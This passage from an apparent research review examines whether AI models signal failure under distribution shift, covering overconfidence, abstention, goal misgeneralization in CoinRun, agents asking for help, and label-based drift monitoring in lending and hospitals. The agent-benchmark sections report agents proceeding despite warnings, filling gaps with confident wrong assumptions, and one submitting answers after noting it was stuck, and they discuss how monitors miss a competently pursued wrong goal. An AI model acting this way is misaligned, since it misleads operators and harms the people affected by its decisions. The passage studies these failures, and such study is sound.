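Local knowledge mattered far more than translation, which made little difference. On the local questions, confidence stated before answering was also almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, with AUROCs of 0.52 and 0.56. Confidence stated after answering was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.287 for GPT-5.4 and 0.255 for Claude, but still far worse than on trivia. Kale cautions that the local questions differ from the trivia in other ways, so unfamiliar facts may not be the whole explanation.

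In MOOD, a change of language set off the Mahalanobis distance on nearly every conversation, but in Kale's tests it hardly affected how accurately the models assessed their own limits. A lack of knowledge made those assessments much worse, and the models' stated confidence did not fall enough to reflect it. Kale also examined 200 wrong answers from across his tests. In those where the model had invented a fact, average confidence was 84% before it answered and 76% afterwards.

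Part of the overconfidence comes from the training and format that turn a raw language model into a chatbot. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open models before and after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. Tuning raised the expected calibration error (ECE) by 13 points on average, and the chat format added nearly 3 more. The models were also 16 to 27 points more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own reply than when it appeared in the user's message, depending on how the researchers asked.

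A developer can improve calibration without retraining by pasting the model's answer into a user message and asking how likely it is to be right. Depending on the form of the question, this cut the average expected calibration error by 0.10 to 0.26. But it corrects a bias present on every question, familiar or not, so it gives no particular reason to expect confidence to drop when the world changes.

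### Guessing instead of abstaining

A model can decline to answer a question without having to state its confidence as an accurate percentage. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, introduced AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of factual knowledge that penalises wrong answers but not refusals. One of its measures, the hallucination rate, is the share of questions a model guesses at, out of those it fails to answer correctly.

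The rate at which models make up an answer when they don't know one can be very low. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page in September 2026, the three lowest rates were 1%, 12% and 13%. If those rates held for 100 questions about a new disease that no model could answer, the first model would make up one answer and the other two would make up 12 and 13.

That is good evidence that developers can build models that abstain, but weaker evidence that abstention would work as an alarm. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the 1% rate, while Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 67%. A model can get a low guessing rate by refusing almost everything, and its refusals would then look much the same before and after an epidemic began.

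The benchmark's questions are also about settled facts. A model may decline to name an obscure official because it detects that it has no answer. When the question is about a patient with a cough, the model has already learned an answer from years of text about colds, and nothing triggers it to abstain.

### Recalibrating during use

Defenders of stated confidence can reply that it can be corrected after a model is released. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (Hedna, Strich and colleagues, 2026) presents SECL, a method that corrects confidence while the model is in use, without labels. It relies on the fact that models are often better at judging an answer than at stating their confidence while they write one.

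SECL tracks the entropy of the model's output, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible tokens. A cumulative test, similar to CUSUM, raises an alarm when entropy drifts upwards. For the next 50 questions, an unmodified copy of the model scores how likely each answer and several alternatives are to be true. The answer's share of the total score becomes the target for the model's stated confidence. If the stated confidence is well off the target, SECL adjusts a small set of added weights to move the confidence part of the way there.

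The team ran four small models through 2,000 questions that switched from arithmetic to general knowledge, then to school science and finally to common misconceptions. The expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.17–0.26 to 0.05–0.11. It fell less when the team reversed the order of the subjects, and for one model it went only from 0.225 to 0.189.

The main obstacle in a crisis is the quality of the self-check rather than speed, since a busy chatbot receives 50 questions in minutes. When Hedna and colleagues replaced the self-check with a worse signal, how often the model gave the same answer in ten attempts, one model's expected calibration error (ECE) rose to 0.432, two and a half times worse than with no correction. For another model, Qwen 2.5-3B, the self-check was less accurate than the stated confidence, so there was nothing to learn from.

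Unfamiliar text weakens the self-check too. Haller and colleagues tested a simpler version on true-or-false statements, and it separated true from false almost perfectly when the wording was ordinary. As typos, translation and odd word order raised the perplexity, this version got worse faster than the two other methods they tried, which read the model's internal representations.

A new disease is a harder case than any of these because the training data has no facts about it, whereas the models could have learned all four of SECL's subjects in training. If a model was trained only on colds, the copy that checks its answer was trained on the same material and will probably approve it. The entropy alarm may never go off either, since the model's entropy can be just as low for the new patients as for the old ones.

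For three of the four models, SECL improved calibration but made confidence worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones, though only slightly for one of the three. An operator who uses confidence to choose which cases to recheck would be worse off.

### Evidence that would settle the point

Drinkall and colleagues have already built the right kind of model. A team could train a larger one on text from before December 2019 and run it, unchanged, on nurses' notes, helpline transcripts and news from the following five months. The team would set each alarm threshold using the same months of earlier years, so that influenza did not trigger it, and would compare notes of similar length. The main result would be the first day on which the number of flagged texts rose clearly above normal. Perplexity or embeddings would be worth using in hospitals if that day came before doctors had raised the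 alarm, but if it came only after "COVID-19" had entered the notes, staff would already know about the change the detector flagged.

The same records could test the fix from MOOD. Reviewers would label each week's flagged conversations as harmless or harmful using only what was known that week, and doctors would label them again with hindsight. The share of harmful conversations that the reviewers had labeled harmless would show how risky it is to teach a detector what is normal during an emergency.

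To test stated confidence in current models, researchers need pairs of equally difficult questions, one about an emergency from before the model's training data ended and one about a similar emergency from afterwards. They should run each pair with and without search results in the prompt. A model would give a usable warning if its confidence fell as far as its accuracy, or if it began to abstain on the later questions while still answering the earlier ones. Abstaining equally often on both would show only that the model was cautious.

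## Whether an agent pursuing the wrong goal would ask for help

An agent that is unsure what to do can ask a person before it acts, but one that has learned the wrong goal may be quite sure, because it knows how to reach that goal. In the best-studied example, a simple video game, agents mostly asked for help after they had already made the mistake, and asking at random times worked at least as well. Language-model agents also tend to carry on when they should stop. Mathematicians have proved guarantees for agents that ask for help, but a crisis is likely to break the assumptions those guarantees depend on.

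### Doubt about an action and doubt about a goal

*Act or Escalate?* (2026) treats asking for help as a comparison of costs. If $p$ is the agent's estimate that its action is right, $c_w$ the cost of acting wrongly and $c_\ell$ the cost of a person's time, the agent should ask when

$$(1-p)\,c_w > c_\ell$$

If a wrong discharge costs 50 times as much as a doctor's review, the agent should ask for one whenever it estimates more than a 2% chance of error.

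The value of $p$ depends on what the agent counts as an error. If the hospital-bed agent has learned to keep waits short, it estimates almost no chance of error in sending a sick patient home, so it doesn't ask for help, however little effort a review takes.

*GIST-CMTF* (2026) makes the same distinction for agents that use software tools. An agent can pick the wrong tool for a known goal, or follow a coherent and valid series of steps towards something nobody asked for.

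A monitor that looks for confused behaviour would miss an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues showed this in a small grid world in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They calculated the probability that a path came from an agent pursuing a goal rather than one following an arbitrary rule. The probability was 0.9999 both for a policy that reached the right square and for one that went straight to where the goal used to be. Only a policy that had lost its way scored low, at 0.07.

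### The moved coin

In the game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and must get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels that varied widely, except that the coin was always at the right-hand end. The agents earned a reward only for reaching the coin. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agents generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level.

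The success rate makes this look better than it is. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in this way got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent mostly picked up coins that happened to be in its path, and its small advantage may have come from being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

During training, a part of the network called the critic estimates the reward still to come. If that estimate dropped when the coin was out of place, the drop could trigger a request for help. Langosco and colleagues checked 950 images from the game and found that a visible coin made no discernible difference to the estimate. The estimate was much higher at the end of the level than anywhere else, so it would tend to rise as the agent left the coin behind.

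Even clear evidence of failure may not help if the agent never learned to use it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes an agent that had to visit several places in the right order and learned to do so by following a partner who knew the order. When new partners visited the places in a random or deliberately bad order, the agent still followed them, even though its inputs included its recent rewards and therefore the penalties for following a bad guide.

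Prevention looks easier than detection. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in just 2% of training levels, the agents became much better at pursuing it. But a developer can do this only for a coincidence she has thought of. To keep the bed-management agent from learning the wrong goal, she would have to train it on weeks when short waits didn't coincide with good care.

### Asking at the wall

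*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such an agent could recover by asking for help. A second agent, trained on levels with moved coins, acted as the expert and chose the first agent's next move whenever the first agent asked. The team ran each method on 1,000 levels and compared how often the agent got the coin for a given share of steps spent asking.

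The first tests used five measures of the agent's doubt about its next move, such as the probability of its preferred action and the entropy of all its action probabilities. The thresholds for asking for help came from the original levels. For example, the agent asked for help when the probability of its preferred action fell below the 20th percentile of its values in training, which happened on about 20% of steps.

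With all five measures, the agent did better than it did without help, even when it asked very rarely, and the measures did not differ significantly. But the agent asked mostly when it reached the far wall, where the coin had always been, and rarely when it met the coin in the middle of the level. It therefore usually asked for help after its plan had already failed.

The team then used an anomaly detector called Deep SVDD, which learns a tight sphere around familiar inputs and flags those far from its centre. It barely beat the uncertainty measures when applied to the raw image, perhaps because a coin is only a few pixels. It did clearly better on the agent's internal features, but the requests for help had no detectable connection with the coin.

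Asking at random did as well as the detector and significantly better than the measures of doubt. A simple calculation suggests why. If an agent asks at random on 10% of steps and spends ten steps near the coin, it has a 65% chance of getting at least one expert move there, while an agent that makes the same number of requests at the wall gets none near the coin.

To see what was possible, Trinh and colleagues trained two controllers on the altered levels, which no real operator could do in advance. Both did far better than any other method. The controller given the raw image asked for help on 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The controller given only the agent's features asked on 6.1% of steps with the coin visible and 13.4% without it. This second controller had learned to ask near ledges, where coins often were.

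Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's features did not represent the coin at all. That may be slightly too strong, because in Langosco and colleagues' agents the coin's pixels had some influence on the critic, though the end wall's had at least as much. Either way, Li and colleagues' objection to detectors built on classifiers applies here too, because training put little pressure on the agent to encode a coin that was always next to a wall.

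### Other games and robots

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 19 environments, including mazes, video games and a simulated robot arm. Its benchmark, YRC-Bench, penalizes the agent for each step on which an expert takes over. None of the 23 methods compared came first in more than three environments. Asking for help at random was again among the strongest.

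Controllers given the raw observations beat those given only the agent's internal signals in 15 of the 19 environments. This supports the explanation from CoinRun, since training an agent to act alone doesn't seem to produce internal signals that easily show when it needs help. However, YRC-Bench is weaker evidence about wrong goals, because its version of CoinRun makes the levels harder and leaves the coin where it was, so an agent mostly fails there through lack of skill.

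The benchmark also shows how hard it is to set the threshold for asking for help. Danesh and colleagues simulated the new conditions by pairing a deliberately undertrained agent with the normal one, which acted as the expert. This usually picked good thresholds, but the undertrained agent has to perform about as badly as the normal one will after the change. The team dropped environments where they couldn't match that performance, and matching it required knowing it beforehand, which nobody does before a crisis.

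### Language-model agents

A language-model agent can ask for help in plain words, and its instructions can tell it to. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, removed or muddled three to five pieces of information in each of 300 programming and database tasks. One task was to count "quick pit stops", with no definition of "quick". The agents had a tool for questioning a simulated colleague, who supplied a missing piece only when asked about it. The table shows the share of tasks solved within three attempts.

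| Model | Database, full information | Database, must ask | Software, full information | Software, must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

These figures understate how good the agents were at asking, because missing a single gap was enough to fail. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps in the database tasks, while GPT-5.3-Codex asked about only 14%. The GPT models typically filled the gaps with confident, wrong assumptions. Claude sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted an answer anyway.

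*Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) is closer to the problem of goals because it removes part of the agent's goal, such as the rule for which box a result belongs in. The agents could ask for the original task, but in the failures the paper describes, they made their final choice without asking for the missing requirement.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair were identical except for one detail that made it wrong to go ahead with the second. An agent passed only if it acted on the first and refused or asked on the second. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best score, 59.5%, and the average was 45.7%. Models scored lowest on tasks with conflicting evidence, averaging 28%.

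Some agents stopped too late, including seven models that cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. When the problem appeared only during the task, 74% of failures involved an agent that continued after receiving the warning sign from one of its tools. A more sensitive detector would have given these agents little new information, and they needed to respond better to the evidence they had.

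Skill at the task didn't predict restraint. Within each model, solving the first task of a pair was almost uncorrelated with stopping in the second (−0.10 on average). Newer Claude and Gemini models stopped more reliably than older ones, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at acting and worse at stopping.

Still, developers can change this behaviour. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, 2025) found that explicit instructions to quit when unsure raised the average safety score of 12 models by 0.40 on a 0-to-3 scale, with almost no loss of helpfulness. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model with a reward of 0.3 for each useful question and a penalty of 0.1 for each useless one. The model asked better questions and solved more tasks, and training on database tasks also helped on software tasks.

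Both remedies address doubts the agent has or gaps a designer has listed in advance. The bed-management agent's instructions might have no gaps, because "Keep waits short" is as clear in an epidemic as it was before.

### What the theory guarantees

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that gets only one attempt. At each step, it sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what he would do. Every action carries some chance of an irreparable mistake, and the agent never learns what that chance was. The aim is to avoid catastrophe almost as well as the mentor while asking less and less often.

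In general, an agent that rarely asks for help can't be guaranteed to avoid catastrophe. If inputs fall into many regions, and knowing the right action in one doesn't help in the others, the agent has to guess in most of them. If 5,000 wrong guesses each carry a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, its chance of avoiding one is under 1%, even if the mentor it could have asked would have been perfectly safe.

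Two conditions make it possible. The mentor must follow a fixed policy from a known family of policies that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. (For some families, the inputs must also not be too concentrated.) And advice must carry over between similar inputs, which Plaut, Zhu and Russell call local generalisation:

$$|\mu(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu(x,\pi^m(x'))| \le L\,\|x-x'\|$$

Here $\mu$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, $\pi^m(x)$ is the mentor's action for input $x$, and $L$ is a constant. If the mentor gave advice about $x'$, using it for a nearby $x$ adds only a little risk. For instance, a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably needs the same treatment as a 3 mm spot.

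The algorithm mostly follows whichever policies have best matched the mentor's past answers, which keeps mistakes rare. Before acting, it finds the most similar case in which the mentor recommended the same action, and asks the mentor for help if that case is too different from the current one. This limits the harm from each mistake. Over a long enough period, the total extra risk compared with the mentor falls to zero, and so does the share of steps on which the algorithm asks for help.

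*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) proved that such an agent can also earn nearly as much reward as the mentor when its actions permanently change its situation. However, the share of steps it spends asking for help may fall very slowly. With $n$ features and $T$ steps, the bound on that share shrinks like $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$. For ten features and a million patients (about 14 years at 200 a day), that factor is still 0.53. The agent might ask much less in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

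This method avoids the CoinRun agent's main fault because requests for help depend on the input rather than on doubt about the next move. It would catch a moved coin if its similarity measure accounted for coins. Plaut and colleagues compare that requirement to having a perfect OOD detector and say their algorithm is not ready for practical use.

### The assumptions a crisis breaks

The man with the cough has the same record as past patients with colds, so the distance to the nearest familiar case is zero and the agent doesn't ask. The guarantee still formally holds, because it compares the agent with a mentor whose advice for a given record never changes, and that mentor would also send the man home. Real doctors change their advice when they learn of the virus, which violates the assumption of a fixed policy.

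The guarantee is also limited by the mentor's ability to handle the new conditions. The expert in the CoinRun experiments had mastered them by training on the moved coins, but no doctor has mastered a new disease in its first weeks.

Finally, the theorem assumes that the mentor answers every request before the agent acts. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that a mentor may not always be available, and in a crisis the staff who would answer are short of time. The theorem limits the total number of requests over a long period but not their timing, so most could come during an epidemic.

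### Evidence that would settle the point

A research team could build a simulated hospital and train an agent to manage its beds during months when short waits and good care go together. The team would then simulate an epidemic in which short waits no longer mean good care, without changing the agent's instructions. It would mainly measure whether the agent first asked for help before its first unsafe discharge. The team should compare the agent with one that makes the same number of requests at random times, and repeat the test with an agent that has the right goal but broken tools.

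If the agent asked for help before the first unsafe discharge and did better than an agent that asked at random, the CoinRun result would look like a limitation of small game-playing networks. If it asked promptly about broken tools but sent sick patients home without asking, operators could not rely on requests for help to reveal a wrong goal. Repeating the epidemic simulation with doctors who answer late, or who don't yet know about the disease, would show how much of the benefit depends on the mentor's speed and knowledge.

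## Changed outcomes behind normal-looking inputs, and the wait for labels

The man with the cough resembles earlier patients, so he doesn't trigger a low confidence score, an out-of-distribution (OOD) alarm or an agent's request for help. Only the outcomes of patients like him can show the hospital that they now need beds. Those outcomes, the labels, reach a hospital within days but can take years to reach a bank, and a crisis can distort or erase them. Closer monitoring of the inputs can't replace them. But a large change can be detected with surprisingly few labels, so the main obstacle is usually getting them in time.

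### Why a monitor of inputs must fail

Suppose a monitor takes a window of *n* inputs, computes some statistic *T* from them, and raises an alarm when *T* exceeds a threshold *c*. The statistic could be the share of patients with coughs, the model's average confidence, or the number of cases an OOD detector flags. All of these depend only on the inputs, because a finished model computes its answer and its confidence from the input alone. The chance of an alarm is

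$$P(\text{alarm}) = \int \mathbf{1}[T(x_1,\dots,x_n) > c]\; p(x_1,\dots,x_n)\; dx_1 \cdots dx_n$$

This formula does not include p(y|x), the probability of each outcome for a given input. If the inputs have the same distribution before and after a change, the integral has the same value, so the detection rate equals the false alarm rate. Lowering the threshold raises both by the same amount. Using a bigger model or an ensemble does not change this, because its outputs are also functions of the inputs.

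The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives an extreme example in which all cats become "dogs" overnight and vice versa, while the pictures stay the same. Nobody who had only the pictures could detect the change. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) states that concept shift cannot be detected in new data without labels, but its proof covers only shifts that leave the inputs unchanged. The claim is too broad because many concept shifts also change the inputs.

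### A lender whose applicants look the same

Suppose a lender makes 1,000 loans a month to people whose credit score has always meant a 4% risk of default. Then refinancing becomes harder, and 12% of new borrowers with that score default, even though their incomes, debts and payment histories look just like those of earlier applicants. The lender earns $600 on each loan that is repaid and loses $6,000 on each default.

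| Each month | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Default rate the model predicts | 4% | 4% |
| Actual defaults | 40 | 120 |
| Eventual profit or loss | $336,000 profit | $192,000 loss |
| Chance of an alarm from an input monitor | 1% | 1% |

If the lender finds out after a year, it will have made 12,000 of these loans, which will produce 960 more defaults than it expected. The input monitor has about an 11% chance of raising at least one alarm during that year, the same as if nothing had changed.

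*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) reports this kind of test on 1.37 million loans from Lending Club, an online lender. Solozobov applied four monitors, which tracked the applicants' features, the model's scores, the entropy of its predictions and its confidence. When he altered the features, the population stability index (PSI) rose by as much as 1.84, far above the usual alarm level of about 0.2. When he altered only the outcomes, all four monitors' readings stayed exactly the same in every period. This was certain in advance because none of the monitors used the outcomes, and Solozobov describes it as a check on the structure rather than a discovery. Keeping the baseline fixed also caused a more practical problem, because ordinary change over the eleven years of loans was enough to push the combined alarm score to its maximum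 in the later periods.

A monitor that reduces each input to one number can also miss a change in the inputs. Hallberg Szabadváry (2026), in *Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales*, demonstrated this with a monitor that used only the confidence of a handwritten-digit classifier. The monitor soon raised an alarm when he replaced the digits with handwritten letters. He then replaced each digit with one of the five letters on which the classifier's confidence was closest to its confidence on that digit. The monitor's readings for these letters were indistinguishable from those for digits.

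Hallberg Szabadváry also proved that the total difference between old and new data, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, splits exactly into a part that shows in the score and a part that doesn't. The hidden part is zero if the score is the likelihood ratio, which an operator cannot calculate before a crisis. A natural crisis is unlikely to match confidences as closely as he did. Still, a lender that tracks only the average credit score could miss a change in who is applying, so it should track the separate fields too.

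### When a crisis does move the inputs

Most real crises leave some trace in the inputs. In label shift, a common pattern, outcomes become more or less frequent but cases with each outcome look the same as before. Suppose a model flags 90% of influenza patients and 10% of other patients. If influenza rises from 5% of patients to 20%, the share the model flags rises from 14% to 26%. This is concept shift, because the chance of influenza has risen for any given record, but counting the flags still reveals it. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) presents a method for detecting such changes quickly without labels. The label-shift assumption fails for a new virus that looks like a cold, because the patients who need beds no longer look like those who needed them before.

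Even when inputs visibly change, the operator may not know what the change means. *DriftSurf* (2020), a paper on adapting to drift, uses the COVID-19 lockdowns as an example. Millions of people temporarily lost work, went into debt and spent their savings. A detector of unfamiliar inputs would have flagged this change. But a model trained before the lockdowns would have rated these people as serious credit risks, although their hardship had a different and perhaps temporary cause. The example is a thought experiment without lending records from 2020, but it shows that a bank could not have learned from an input alarm alone whether its model had become too strict or too lenient.

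Lenders often score a borrower only once, when he applies, so a monitor of applications can't detect later changes in his circumstances. *Bank transactions embeddings help to uncover current macroeconomics* (2021) describes a borrower whom a model rated as good but who then lost his job in the pandemic and defaulted. The paper instead uses clients' continuing bank transactions to predict the daily default rate across a whole portfolio. Adding such data makes part of an otherwise hidden change in outcomes visible in the inputs.

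### Lending before the 2008 crisis

American lending in the years before 2008 is the best-documented example of the relationship between inputs and outcomes changing while the data looked familiar. *The failure of models that predict failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015) examines subprime mortgages, which are home loans to riskier borrowers, issued from 1997 to 2006. Lenders were increasingly selling these loans to investors who saw only certain recorded facts about each borrower, so lenders had less reason to consider anything else they knew, such as whether a borrower had large expenses coming. As a result, the borrowers who received loans became riskier than earlier borrowers with similar records. A default model fitted to the early years predicted too few defaults in the later ones. In the University of Michigan's *Subprime mortgage crisis*, Rajan blamed the failure on models that ignored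 how lenders' incentives had changed.

Labels did not expose the problem promptly either. Demyanyk and Van Hemert (2011), in *Understanding the Subprime Mortgage Crisis*, found that loan quality, measured as performance adjusted for borrower and loan characteristics and economic conditions, fell for six years in a row before the crisis. But according to the abstract of a conference version, *Understanding the subprime mortgage crisis*, fast-rising house prices masked the problem between 2003 and 2005. Borrowers who could not keep up their payments could often avoid default by selling or refinancing a house that had gained value. A lender checking its default rate in 2005 would have had accurate labels and still drawn the wrong conclusion about what would happen when prices fell.

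Zhang, Bui and Apley (2020), in *Concept Drift Monitoring and Diagnostics of Supervised Learning Models via Score Vectors*, show when a monitor that uses labels would have raised an alarm. They used records of 196,587 credit card customers from a major financial company, 3,536 of whom defaulted within nine months of opening an account. They trained models on data from 2003 to 2005, set alarm limits on data from 2006, and ran two monitors on data from January 2007 to August 2008.

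The first monitor tracked the share of customers the model classified wrongly. The second tracked a quantity called the score vector, which in a logistic regression is the prediction error multiplied by each of the customer's inputs:

$$s = (y - \hat p(x))\,x$$

Here *y* is 1 for a default and 0 otherwise, and $\hat p(x)$ is the predicted chance of default. If the prediction is 4%, each default contributes 0.96 times the inputs and each repayment contributes −0.04 times the inputs. The errors average zero when 4% of customers default and 0.08 when 12% do. The monitor keeps a separate average for each input, so it can also detect a change that makes the model worse for one group and better for another, even if the overall error rate stays the same.

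The score vector gave a steady alarm from March 2007, nine months before the stock market began its long fall, while the error rate did so only from January 2008. Customers with the same characteristics had become more likely to default, and signs of this appeared from about June 2006. Zhang and colleagues dated each customer by the day the outcome became known, so these dates include the wait for labels. However, they ran the monitors years afterwards and did not test whether the applicants' characteristics had also shifted. Their study is strong evidence that the relationship between characteristics and default changed before the crash, but it does not show whether an input monitor would have raised an alarm first.

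The damage also depends on the model. *Predicting Consumer Default* (2019) found that conventional credit scores became much worse at ranking borrowers by risk during the 2007–2009 recession, while its own deep learning model ranked them about as well as before. At the height of the recession, though, somewhat more people defaulted than that model predicted. A lender would have fared better using it to choose the safest applicants than using it to decide how much to set aside for losses.

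### How long the labels take

A hospital learns within days whether a patient needed a bed. If it uses a model to predict whether patients will die within 30 days, it has to wait the full 30 days to know that a patient survived. Financial outcomes usually take longer to observe.

| Outcome | Typical wait | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a payment was fraudulent | 30 to 180 days | Solozobov |
| Whether a new card customer defaults within nine months | up to 9 months | Zhang and colleagues |
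| Whether a consumer loan is repaid | 12 to 36 months | Solozobov |
| Whether a suspicious transfer was money laundering | sometimes years | Solozobov |

Some of this delay comes from the definition of the outcome, so faster computers would not shorten it. *Bank transactions embeddings help to uncover current macroeconomics* counts a client as in default once a payment is at least 90 days overdue. If the first payment falls due after a month, even a client who never pays anything is not counted until about four months after taking out the loan.

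Good and bad outcomes also arrive at different times. A card customer can default in the second month, but the company cannot record that he avoided default until the ninth. Every label so far for accounts opened two months ago is therefore a default, which makes the default rate look very high even in a normal year. The company can correct for this by comparing accounts of the same age, such as by comparing the share of customers who missed a payment in their first two months this year and last year. Early signs like missed payments are available before the final label but measure something slightly different.

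### How a crisis spoils the labels

Payment holidays, which many lenders granted in 2020, can hide defaults. A borrower with permission to skip payments is not overdue, so the 90-day count does not start. Suppose 120 of the lender's 1,000 borrowers cannot pay, but 100 of them take a holiday. The lender records 20 defaults, or 2%, and its model appears to perform better than it did when 4% defaulted. The other defaults appear only after the holidays end, if at all.

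A shortage of tests distorts medical labels. Suppose 100 patients arrive with coughs, 40 of them have the new virus, and the hospital can test only the sickest 20. If 16 of those tests are positive, the infection rate among tested patients is 80%, twice the true rate for all 100. If the hospital's database records everyone without a positive test as uninfected, the recorded rate is 16%. Either number would mislead an engineer who used it to check or retrain a model.

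The triage model's own label has a similar weakness, because it records whether a patient was admitted, not whether he should have been. If 40 of the 100 patients need beds but only 15 beds are free, 85 patients go home. A model that predicted "goes home" for all 100 would score 85% accuracy, although only 60 should have gone home, and its score would be even higher if fewer beds were free.

Staff may also stop recording outcomes when they are overwhelmed or when a power cut shuts down the computers. The missing records would then come mostly from the worst days, so an error rate calculated from the rest would be too low. A lender that responds to bad news by refusing more applicants never learns which of the people it turned away would have repaid.

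### Estimating accuracy without labels

Researchers have developed several ways to estimate a model's accuracy on new data before the labels arrive. The simplest is to average the model's confidence in its predictions, so an average of 80% gives an estimated accuracy of 80%. This works only if the model is calibrated on the new data, and Ovadia and colleagues found that this becomes less likely as the shift grows.

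Average thresholded confidence (ATC), from *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022), avoids the need for calibrated percentages. It has three steps:

1. Measure the model's error rate on labelled past data. Suppose the triage model was wrong about 100 of 1,000 patients, or 10%.
2. Find the confidence level that has the same share of past patients below it. If 100 of the 1,000 predictions had a confidence under 65%, the threshold is 65%.
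3. Count the new patients below that threshold. If they are 280 of this week's 1,400, the estimated error rate is 20%.

The method assumes that the old threshold still gives the correct error rate on the new data. The paper finds that this often holds for modern neural networks in a wide range of settings. When it doesn't, some other threshold would give the correct rate, but finding it would require the missing labels.

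A third method, difference of confidence (DoC), uses practice shifts to estimate how much accuracy tends to fall when average confidence falls by a given amount, and assumes the real shift will resemble them. All three methods use only the inputs and the model's outputs, so the proof applies to them. In the lending example, they would keep estimating 96% accuracy while true accuracy fell to 88%.

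Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, proves that there is no way around this through a related problem. Quantification means estimating how common an outcome is in a set of unlabelled cases. For models with two possible answers, a perfect solution to any one of the three problems in the title would provide perfect solutions to the other two:

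- If the lender could calibrate its model perfectly on the new applicants, the average predicted risk would be the true default rate.
- If it could estimate the default rate of any group perfectly, it could group applicants by score and use each group's default rate as a calibrated prediction.
- If it could predict accuracy perfectly, it could work out the default rate. Suppose the model labels 100 of 1,000 applicants as future defaulters and is right about 60% of those and 95% of the rest. The number of defaulters is then 60 + 45 = 105.

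A company that sells a label-free estimate of accuracy also implicitly claims to know how common the outcome has become. In a pandemic, epidemiologists are trying to find that out.

Moreo also tested practical versions of these methods. For covariate shift, he trained classifiers to tell positive from negative reviews on one website, then mixed in more and more reviews from another. The table gives the average error of the accuracy estimates, in percentage points, for one language model, RoBERTa. The first column of figures shows the error from assuming that accuracy had not changed.

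| Training reviews, then added reviews | No change assumed | ATC | DoC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp (businesses), then Rotten Tomatoes (films) | 11.3 | 2.6 | 5.7 |
| Rotten Tomatoes, then IMDb (films) | 2.5 | 5.4 | 4.1 |

The methods helped a lot in the first case, where accuracy changed considerably, and did harm in the second. None of the methods tested could make up for the strongest covariate shifts. The best method also depended on the kind of shift, which an operator seldom knows in the first week of a crisis. When Moreo estimated how common an outcome was, the methods that did best under covariate shift were among the worst under label shift, and vice versa.

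### Tests that react only to harm

A drift detector can raise an alarm over a harmless change, such as an increase in ambulance patients whose risk the model estimates correctly. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) describes a method that tests for harm directly. The method uses labelled cases to keep a running estimate of the model's error rate, or another measure of loss, and raises an alarm when the estimate has risen by more than a margin the operator set in advance.

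The method also accounts for constant checking. An ordinary test with a 5% false alarm rate, run every week, has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year if the weeks are independent. A sequential test limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often someone checks.

One way to build such a test is to place imaginary bets. Suppose the lender will tolerate a default rate of up to 5%. It starts with a stake of $1 and multiplies it by 2.4 after each default and by about 0.93 after each repayment. At a default rate of 5%, the stake stays the same on average, and at lower rates it shrinks. Ville's inequality guarantees that if the true rate is 5% or lower, the stake has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching $100. If the true rate is 12%, the stake typically reaches $100 after about 120 loans.

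At 1,000 loans a month, the lender makes 120 loans in about four days. Nearly all of the delay in detecting this change would therefore come from waiting to learn what happened to those loans. Getting labels faster could save months, compared with days for a better statistical test. The number of cases matters more for smaller changes, which the theory of detection delay covers.

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) tries to avoid the wait for labels. As Solozobov describes it, a second model learns to predict the first model's errors, and the test uses those predictions instead of the real errors. This can distinguish a harmful change from a harmless one when new cases move into a region where the first model was already weak. For example, if the triage model has always done badly with elderly patients, the second model will predict more errors when more of them arrive.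 But the second model learned from old labels, so for the man with the cough it predicts the low error rate that was true of colds.

### Buying a few labels early

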